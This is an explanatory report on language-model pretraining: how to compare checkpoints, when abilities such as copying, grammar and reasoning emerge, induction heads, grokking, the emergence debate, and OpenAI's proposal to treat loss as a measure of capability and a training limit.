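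| | General tests | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, pass@16 | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at 20 billion | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Snapshot at 20 billion | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Finished at 40 billion | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| Snapshot at 40 billion | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

On the general tests, the snapshots score about a third of a point below the finished models, while doubling the training adds about three points, so either kind can be used to judge the effect of more pretraining. In mathematics, the snapshots are seriously misleading. Their Level 1 pass@16 falls from 11.44 to 9.38 between 20 and 40 billion tokens, which makes the extra training appear harmful, but the finished models barely change.

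The single-answer scores are weak evidence because they rest on so few correct answers. Level 1 has 437 test problems, so 2.97% and 1.37% mean 13 and 6 correct answers. The pass@16 gap at 40 billion tokens, about 78 problems against 41, is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but chance variation in fine-tuning could account for part of it, since each row describes one fine-tuned model. Qi and colleagues attribute the gaps to both missing learning-rate decay and data repetition, which the shorter runs included and the snapshots had not yet reached. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

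The experiments without decay provide evidence for the opposite conclusion. The undecayed models had higher loss before fine-tuning, but afterwards they scored 0.3 points better than the best decayed model at one billion parameters and 1.1 points better at 8 billion. The advantage was 0.7 points for the smaller model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The tests covered following instructions, truthfulness and academic knowledge, and the researchers searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model separately.

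They attribute the reversal to the shape of the loss. Decayed models ended up where the loss curves two to three times more sharply, so the same change to the parameters during fine-tuning disturbs them more. Across the seven schedules they tried with one-billion-parameter models, sharper curvature correlated with lower scores after fine-tuning (−0.71), but seven is a small sample.

The two studies used different tests and fine-tuning data, so they don't directly contradict each other. The penalty in loss is well established. Whether it persists after fine-tuning seems to depend on the task and on how carefully the developer tunes that stage. A gain of 0.3 points is small enough to be chance.

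### Scores swing between neighbouring checkpoints

Even with a perfect schedule, benchmark scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed models with one billion parameters through their last 30 checkpoints and found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. The gap between snapshots and finished runs in the EvoLM table is much smaller, at a third of a point, but it is an average over six tests, which should vary less than a single test.

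In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) found no consistent relation between a model's size and the average change in its score between neighbouring checkpoints over the last fifth of training. They tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Its average over all categories was steadier, at 47.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong long after the early part of training.

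Some tests are noisier than others. *Olmo 3* examined the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no.

One method that helps is to average the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints and test the resulting model. When Nishida and colleagues did this with the 13-billion-parameter model, one of their averages raised the overall score from 47.7% to 48.3% and cut the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points. They show mathematically that the averaged model should score about as well as its checkpoints do on average, which explains the smaller swings but not the higher score. A possible reason for the higher score, based on the valley picture, is that jumps in opposite directions cancel, so the averaged parameters lie closer to the river.

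Averaging parameters across snapshots gives part of the benefit of learning-rate decay. In the 210-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging considerably lowered the loss of snapshots trained at a constant learning rate, though not as much as decay did. Averaged snapshots from a cosine run came close to shorter cosine runs that had finished. Averaging is the best option available to someone who has only the saved checkpoints and cannot train further.

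The other way is to test each checkpoint separately and average the scores, which makes the measurement more reliable without changing the model. When Heineman and colleagues predicted which of two partly trained models would be ahead at the end of training, averaging the scores improved their predictions at almost every stopping point.

They also replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A small model that solves almost none of the problems can still show steady progress on this measure. For each test, they divided the spread of scores among different models by the noise between checkpoints. Switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

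### Rules for a fair comparison

Someone who wants to know what extra training did for a model can avoid most of these errors with a few precautions.

1. Compare finished runs, or finish both snapshots in the same way, with a decay over the same share of steps and on the same kind of text. Count the tokens used in the decay. If one model decays on ordinary web text and the other on selected mathematics and code, the comparison measures the text as well.

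2. If no further training is possible, compare two snapshots from the constant-rate part of the run, so that both carry a similar penalty. Hägele and colleagues cite two studies that found the right ratio of tokens to parameters from constant-rate runs without any decay. The scores of such models are still lower than they could be, so they are safer for comparing two stages than for stating what either model can do.

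3. Give both models the same fine-tuning data, but look for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. A rate that suits one may damage the other.

4. Average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints and report the spread. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested their models every 1,000 steps and called a gain stable only if its mean over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation.

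5. Repeat the most important comparison with different random starting points, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did three times for theirs. When that costs too much, the swing between checkpoints is a usable substitute. In 20 training runs with one billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues found that tests with large swings between checkpoints were mostly the same ones whose scores depended heavily on the random start or the order of the text.

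## Which abilities appear early, which late, and do they arrive suddenly?

A language model learns to copy and to write grammatically early in pretraining. It learns facts and common sense next, and its code and multi-step reasoning are often still improving when pretraining ends. Most test scores climb gradually, but at least one ability, reusing patterns from earlier in the same text, appears within a short stretch of training. Researchers disagree about how many other abilities appear this suddenly.

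### One model at 54 points in its pretraining

The ZGCM Team tested its 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning at 54 checkpoints, from 40 billion to 4.19 trillion training tokens. *ZGCM-1* groups the results into four stages, each an average over five neighbouring checkpoints. Scores are percentages, and the last column shows the gain from the third stage to the fourth.

| Test | Subject | 0.04–0.07 trillion tokens | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | 3.67–4.18 trillion | Late gain |
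|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 26.37 | 48.32 | 56.94 | 59.52 | 2.58 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 24.80 | 60.80 | 72.40 | 78.80 | 6.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 19.02 | 57.70 | 64.26 | 67.87 | 3.61 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 13.66 | 28.29 | 36.46 | 43.54 | 7.08 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 11.52 | 38.64 | 57.12 | 59.09 | 1.97 |
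| Minerva Math | Harder mathematics | 6.80 | 20.40 | 32.80 | 38.40 | 5.60 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Arithmetic problems with altered names and numbers | 1.20 | 25.60 | 49.20 | 64.00 | 14.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 24.96 | 56.07 | 69.74 | 75.90 | 6.16 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 24.56 | 42.75 | 52.69 | 57.15 | 4.46 |
| PIQA | Handling everyday objects | 53.80 | 64.78 | 69.78 | 74.89 | 5.11 |
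| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50.71 | 65.98 | 66.14 | 68.98 | 2.84 |

The model improved on every test, and most of the improvement came before 2.5 trillion tokens. By then it had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU and 76% on HumanEval. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.58 points on MMLU but 7.08 on HumanEval, so stopping at 2.5 trillion would have left the model about 4% below its final MMLU score and 16% below its final HumanEval score.

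Between 1.0 and 2.5 trillion training tokens, the model gained six to seven points per doubling of tokens on both MMLU and HumanEval. After that, it gained about four points per doubling on MMLU and about eleven on HumanEval, so its progress in programming had not begun to slow.

These differences are based on few questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the late gain is about 12 more correct programs. The team used only 50 questions from GSM-Symbolic, so the 14.80-point gain there is about seven more correct answers. The tests also don't divide neatly into knowledge learned early and reasoning learned late, since the model gained less on GSM8K than on PIQA after 2.5 trillion tokens.

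The team kept the learning rate constant throughout training, so all 54 snapshots can be compared fairly. But after the first trillion tokens, the team raised the share of code and mathematics in the training text and added text written to teach reasoning. Some of the later gains in those subjects may come from these changes.

Results from mid-training suggest that the supply of mathematics and code matters a great deal. In that stage, the team trained the model on another 600 billion tokens, about a seventh as many as in pretraining, with code and mathematics each making up roughly 20%. It then applied the same kind of short fine-tuning to checkpoints from before and after mid-training. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.83% to 74.12%, and the score on a stricter version of HumanEval rose from 43.29% to 73.78%. The new text does not account for all of the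 improvement, because the last checkpoint had three passes of fine-tuning instead of two and the team had halved the learning rate for mid-training. Still, mathematical and coding abilities probably appear late in pretraining partly because models learn them slowly from general web text.

### Copying first, reasoning last

The first ZGCM-1 checkpoint tested had already trained on 40 billion tokens. Researchers use open collections of checkpoints to see what happens before that point and whether other models learn in the same order. The two main collections are Pythia, a family of models of many sizes trained on 300 billion tokens, and the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

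In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models on 91 small tasks. The models, which included Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint that got more than 80% of it right. The models first learned to copy and, in simple cases, to work out who a pronoun refers to. Next they learned to capitalize letters, then to change word forms, such as "run" to "running". Translation and other tasks that need knowledge followed, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

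The models learned the tasks in much the same order. When Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when each model learned them, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The lowest was 0.64, between models from different families that differed greatly in size. The agreement was considerably weaker when they counted a task as learned once a model reached a set share of its own best score, rather than a fixed pass mark. A weak model that never gets beyond 10% on a task can reach its own best early without being able to do the task at all.

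Some of the tasks combine simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. If models build complex abilities out of simple ones, they should learn the parts first. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either part. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three before both. So models usually learn the parts first, but they may not solve a combined task in the steps a person would take.

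*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked at even earlier checkpoints, comparing the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books." and "I love book." In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct form began to rise before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then it was roughly 30 times that of the incorrect form.

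The same researchers concluded that models learn word meanings much later. They measured how closely a word's internal representation at each checkpoint resembled the final one. The resemblance levelled off after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in OLMo 3. Both figures are about a third of the training text, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 5.9 trillion for OLMo 3. This evidence is weaker because the measure compares each checkpoint with the end of its own run, so the timing may reflect the length of the run as much as the learning of meaning.

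Grammar also settles early in *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), which used BLiMP to test whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A 254-million-parameter model reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 80 billion. Meanwhile, its average on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues kept rising and ended at 77.3%. When the same model trained first on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, it ended at 87.4% on those tasks but was not meaningfully better than the others on BLiMP.

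An earlier study, *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a similar order in six larger models, with 7 to 67 billion parameters. Scores on common-sense tests such as PIQA and HellaSwag rose quickly before the models had trained on 300 billion tokens, then gradually levelled off. Scores on MMLU and ARC improved later.

That seems to conflict with ZGCM-1, whose PIQA and HellaSwag scores were still rising after 2.5 trillion tokens. The difference is probably due to how the researchers asked the questions. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, while the ZGCM Team had the model write its answer. To do well when it has to write the answer, a model must also understand what form of reply the question calls for. ZGCM-1's earliest checkpoints scored close to chance on all seven multiple-choice tests in the table, even though they could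 already write some correct programs. An ability can therefore seem to appear late because the model learns the test's format late.

### How a model learns to use earlier text

The best-documented sudden change happens within the first few billion tokens of training. It involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the standard language model design) that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and described how some of these heads learn to complete repeated patterns (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

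Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A good guess for the next word is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the last time. Two heads work together to make this guess:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token just before it. The representation of "sat" now records that it came after "cat".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token that came after an earlier copy of the current token, "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

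The rule works for any tokens, even in a random sequence, where patterns memorized from real text can't help. The researchers identified induction heads by giving the models a random sequence twice and checking which heads helped to predict the repeat.

They also measured how much a model benefits from a long context. Their score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A score near zero means the extra 450 tokens don't help, and a more negative score means the model makes better use of them. In every model with more than one layer, this score improved sharply early in training, just as the induction heads formed. The models gained most of their ability to learn from context in that short period. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings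 of models. The overall loss curve had only a small bump at that point, so someone watching the loss alone could easily have missed the change.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause a model's ability to use context. They changed the network so that each head could look up the previous token directly, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, then formed them and learned to use context, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. Switching off the induction heads in small trained models also removed much of this ability. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads and the ability appear at the same time.

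The small model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) had to label an item by copying the label of a matching item earlier in the sequence. At first it learned to choose at random between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%, just as induction heads formed. But according to Barez and colleagues, many heads in such experiments developed this copying behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole model.

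Five billion tokens is about 0.1% of ZGCM-1's pretraining. If its induction heads formed on a similar schedule, all 54 of its tested checkpoints already had them. Training would have to stop extremely early for a model not to form them.

### Grokking

With induction heads, the loss and the ability improved at about the same time. But in some small experiments, a model fits its training examples almost perfectly long before it can handle new ones. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking.

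A typical task is modular addition, in which a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 97, then 50 + 60 gives 13. There are only 9,409 possible pairs, so researchers can train a small transformer repeatedly on some of them and test it on the rest. The model soon gets all its training examples right, while its accuracy on the test pairs stays close to chance. After many more passes through the same examples, test accuracy suddenly climbs. Anyone who stopped training before then would conclude that the model had memorised the answers without learning modular addition.

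In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these models had been doing in the meantime. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. With w = 2πm/p for some whole number m, it could use the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

to find the angle for a + b. An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, which gives the remainder automatically. The network built this method gradually during the flat period, while the memorised answers still controlled its output. As Barez and colleagues recount, test accuracy rose sharply when the method was complete and the network dropped the memorised answers.

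The usual explanation for the switch is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the model's parameters during training. Memorising is quicker to learn, but it needs larger parameters to produce equally confident answers, so weight decay eventually favours the general method. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a model that had learned the general method could return to memorising if it was trained further on a much smaller set of examples, because memorising fewer examples takes smaller parameters. Their experiments confirmed this.

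Large language models train on enormous, varied text and see most of it only about once, so they have far less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They tested ten checkpoints, each after a short fine-tuning on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

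The researchers did not find grokking in the model as a whole. Its loss settled at different times on different texts, and its test scores also rose at different times. They then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar test questions. Within these pairs, the model began to answer the questions correctly some time after its loss on the texts had settled, a pattern they called local grokking. The delay was longer for harder material.

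The evidence for a sudden leap is weaker than it looks. The researchers grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group was bound to show a jump at that checkpoint. A low loss on a text also doesn't prove that the model had memorised it, because the model may have predicted it well from similar texts, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

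Their measurements inside the model are more informative. The model divides its work among small networks called experts. Even after its loss on a set of texts had mostly stopped changing, the routes that different texts took through the experts kept becoming more alike. This suggests that the model was still finding common ways to process them.

Other work has found internal changes before performance improves. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which attention-based circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was at a plateau, shortly before it improved rapidly. But Barez and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that the numerical results of grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking could become more relevant as developers run out of new text and have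 to train repeatedly on the same data. In an ordinary pretraining run, though, a flat test score gives little reason to expect a sudden improvement later.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the jumps?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, seemed to be missing in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance as models grew, then rose steeply. The finding was mainly about scale, but it raised the question of whether abilities also appear suddenly during training. If they do, a checkpoint with no sign of an ability might be close to acquiring it.

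Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring could produce these jumps. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
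| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount in each row, but the chance of a correct answer rises by 0.09, then 0.15, then 0.25. The score rises faster and faster even though the model improves steadily. This effect is stronger for longer answers. For a fifty-token answer, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13, so the weaker model would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 such problems.

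Schaeffer and colleagues supported the argument with data as well as arithmetic. When they used continuous measures or larger tests, many of the reported jumps became smooth curves. They also found that most of the scoring methods in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed no emergent abilities, and they produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, questions the criteria Schaeffer and colleagues used to classify a result as emergent.

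The reply explains some jumps well, but the ten-token example produces a curve that bends upwards without a sudden step. A steep jump requires either long answers or a rapid change in accuracy per token. The argument also doesn't explain why accuracy per token improves when it does.

A smoother score also doesn't make the ability more useful, since a program with one wrong character may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that whether a jump is real depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. The rise from 0.11 to 0.60 is a large change in what the model can do for someone who needs working programs, although the steady rise in accuracy per token is a better guide for forecasting that change.

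### Jumps that remain with smoother scores

Some jumps remain when researchers change the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Both tests are multiple-choice, so long answers can't explain the jumps. The researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and then with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Performance still began to improve at a particular point, which they linked to the model's loss. The 2025 survey lists other tasks where the jump remained after the measure changed, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation from French to English.

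Results from repeated training runs are harder to explain as an effect of scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random starting weights and other chance features of training. On addition problems with longer numbers than the models had trained on, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. If models tend to end up in one of two groups, training only one model at each size can produce a jump between sizes, even though the share of successful runs grows gradually.

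In a 2025 study of repeated Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that models with different random starts usually acquired abilities at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. The addition task may be an exception, one that a small model either works out or doesn't.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a sudden change during training. Several continuous measures of the model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. The researchers take this as evidence that the model reorganised internally. The model was small, though, and a large one may learn so many things at once that no single change stands out.

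Many sudden changes can in fact add up to a smooth curve. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns a long list of separate skills, roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss. Suppose that the k-th skill on the list reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive constant. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the reduction still to come is

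Σ 1/k^(1+α), summed over all k > n, which is approximately 1/(αnᵅ).

This falls smoothly as n grows, like the terms of the Chinchilla law, even if the model learns each skill instantly. The idea is hard to test directly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the separate skills that researchers extract this way often do not match anything a person would recognise as a skill.

Barez and colleagues provide some more direct evidence of sudden improvement. They describe a method called POLCA, which tracks the loss on individual training examples and groups those whose losses change together. Some groups improved abruptly at an identifiable point, while the average loss showed nothing unusual. Pass/fail scoring cannot explain this, because the method uses the loss, which has no pass mark.

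Neither a smooth loss curve nor a sudden rise in a test score is therefore enough to show whether a particular ability changed suddenly. In many cases, researchers can find out by checking a continuous measure on the same task, at several checkpoints and with more than one random start. Predicting a jump is harder. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this effect grew with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Researchers found most other proposed warning signs by looking back at saved checkpoints after they already knew which ability had emerged.

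## Does the loss at the stopping point measure intelligence?

Among models trained in the same way on the same text, loss predicts average ability well. If a large model stopped early and a smaller one trained for longer have the same loss, they score about the same on many tests. Loss is much less reliable for comparing models from different developers, and it doesn't reflect most of what a model gains in post-training. These limits now matter in practice because OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to use loss as a common measure of progress and to agree on a level they will not train past.

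### Equal loss, similar behaviour

Good evidence comes from OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They all use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) measured the perplexity of checkpoints from six of these models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on text kept out of training. Perplexity ranks models in the same order as loss.

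The researchers then tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Each question followed two worked examples, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. The curves separated when they plotted accuracy against tokens or compute instead. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of tokens, while smaller models, except the very smallest, were more accurate after the same amount of compute.

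If this also holds for newer models, the half-trained 70-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla example would do about as well on such tests as the finished model half its size, because their losses are the same.

Xia and colleagues found similar agreement in the predictions of individual tokens. After a tenth of its training, a small model had stopped getting better at predicting some tokens, mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation. Larger models had also stopped improving on these tokens. On some other tokens, the small model got worse as it trained, while larger models got worse and then better. These trends also matched across model sizes when the researchers plotted them against perplexity. They concluded that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that perplexity shows how far along a model is. However, their categories covered only about 60% of the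 tokens.

Two models with the same overall loss can still assign different probabilities to particular kinds of text. To find text to which small models assign higher probability than large ones do, the researchers subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's and generated text from the result. The text was grammatical but odd. One sentence opens with "Fortunately" and then says the day wasn't great. Early in training, all the models assigned such text increasing probability. The smallest stayed at that stage, while the larger ones later assigned it lower probability.

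### From loss to test scores

A lower loss doesn't by itself help a model choose between two answers. Larger OPT models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong options, and accuracy rose because the gap between the two widened. On six tasks where scores had seemed to jump, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08. The gap began to widen at the same point in the two largest models. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the same kind of gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in OPT checkpoints, and generally finds none at the start of training.

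Gadre and colleagues, whose experiments on overtraining also tested the scaling law, turned the link between loss and test scores into a formula:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on a fixed sample of web text, and the other letters are constants fitted to real models. The constant ε is the error of a model that predicts text very badly. As L falls, the second term grows and the error shrinks. The curve also gets steeper, so if the loss falls by 0.1 and then by another 0.1, the second fall reduces the error e^(0.1γ) times as much as the first. A small improvement in loss late in training may therefore still reduce the error a good deal.

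Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to six models, which took about 1,000 hours on one A100 chip. They then predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests to within one percentage point. That model used 20 times as much compute as the six combined. Errors on individual tests were harder to predict, and the method works only among models trained on the same data.

The choice of tests also limits what we can learn from the formula. The researchers started with 46 tests and kept those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points or more above chance. They report that including tests such as MMLU, where small models are close to guessing, does not invalidate their results. But the formula predicts an average across tests, so it can't be used to predict when a particular new ability will appear.

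Later evidence is mixed. "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) supports the link, because performance on two multiple-choice exams began to improve at a particular loss. The experiments without learning-rate decay are evidence against it, because the models with higher loss scored slightly better after fine-tuning.

Xia and colleagues cite earlier studies by Wettig and colleagues and by Tay and colleagues, both from 2022, in which a lower loss did not always lead to better results after fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of text and found that lower perplexity did not go with better learning from examples, though they used only four tasks and a few checkpoints. The OPT results are more extensive, but they cover only multiple-choice questions and one family of models.

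### OpenAI's case for loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that pretraining creates most of a model's surprising new abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but OpenAI has used loss to track its pretraining for years.

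Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A good compression program uses short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so the average length of these codes is the loss converted to bits. A model with a loss of 0.76 could compress the same text into 23% less space than one with a loss of 0.99.

The essay gives those two numbers as log-perplexity, another name for loss. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the models did not see in training, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

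| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Later models | Strong cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A later model | New results on open mathematics problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown | 50–51% |

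The difference between 37% and 47% compounds over a passage. These typical probabilities are geometric means, so they can be multiplied together. Over ten tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the real text about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, and over a hundred tokens, about ten billion times.

These are separate models that differ in size, design, data and compute, so OpenAI did not observe the abilities appearing one after another in a single training run. We can only guess that a 2026 model stopped at 0.91 would have GPT-4's abilities. The OPT results make that plausible for models from one family trained on the same text, but OpenAI's models probably aren't such a family.

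The gap is also much larger than a modest cut in training would produce. A 70-billion-parameter model would have to stop after about 2% of its 1.4 trillion training tokens to end with a loss 0.23 higher than if it had trained on all of them, according to the Chinchilla law with the replication's constants. This is only a rough estimate, because code differs from the text used to fit that law.

Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at each level in the table, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. People can therefore use loss to tell that something new may be coming, but not what it will be.

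The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that many things at OpenAI improved at once, so a jump in mathematical ability alongside a lower loss doesn't show that the lower loss caused the jump. This criticism applies less to the OPT comparison, because the data and training methods were much the same throughout.

### The same loss, three years apart

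On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later and is far more capable. thezvi infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

Pachocki accepts that loss misses this kind of progress. He writes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. But he replies that the ability was already there to be drawn out. GPT-4 could make good use of chains of thought, which is why OpenAI went on to train models specifically for them.

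If he is right, loss measures how capable developers could make a model with enough further work, and the released model may be much less capable. This makes loss more useful for forecasting than for describing a system available today. A loss of about 0.91 would describe models ranging from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and nobody knows how much more capable further work could make a model with that loss. The problem is less serious when comparing two copies that go through identical post-training, because any difference between them then starts in pretraining.

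The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart, which is nearly flat for years and then falls steeply, is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. A small sample makes each value less certain, although testing every model on the same sample reduces chance variation in comparisons between them.

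The tokenizer is another possible source of error. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the chart could understate progress after GPT-4. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems themselves.

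### Comparing different developers

Tokenizers make losses harder to compare when the models come from different companies. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token even if they predict the text only as well as OpenAI's.

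Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,200. A model using the first tokenizer has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 800 for the whole file. A model that uses the second and predicts the file equally well also has a total loss of 800, but its loss per token is only 0.67. The second model would appear to have passed the level where Pachocki expects new abilities, even though it predicts the file no better than the first.

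Dividing by the length of the file in bytes solves this:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then get the same score. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy and that the company had not proposed a specific rule. Davidmanheim answered that a good-faith attempt at a common rule would not leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting.

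Microsoft could skip the adjustment because its MAI-2 Base model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test data.

Changing the unit does not correct for differences in training data. A developer whose training text includes more code of the kind OpenAI writes will get a better score on OpenAI's codebase, whatever its model can do elsewhere. Pachocki left his own company's GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given what they trained on, their ability to predict code is weak evidence of their general abilities. He thinks developers can find fair ways to compare models if they agree to be open about their results.

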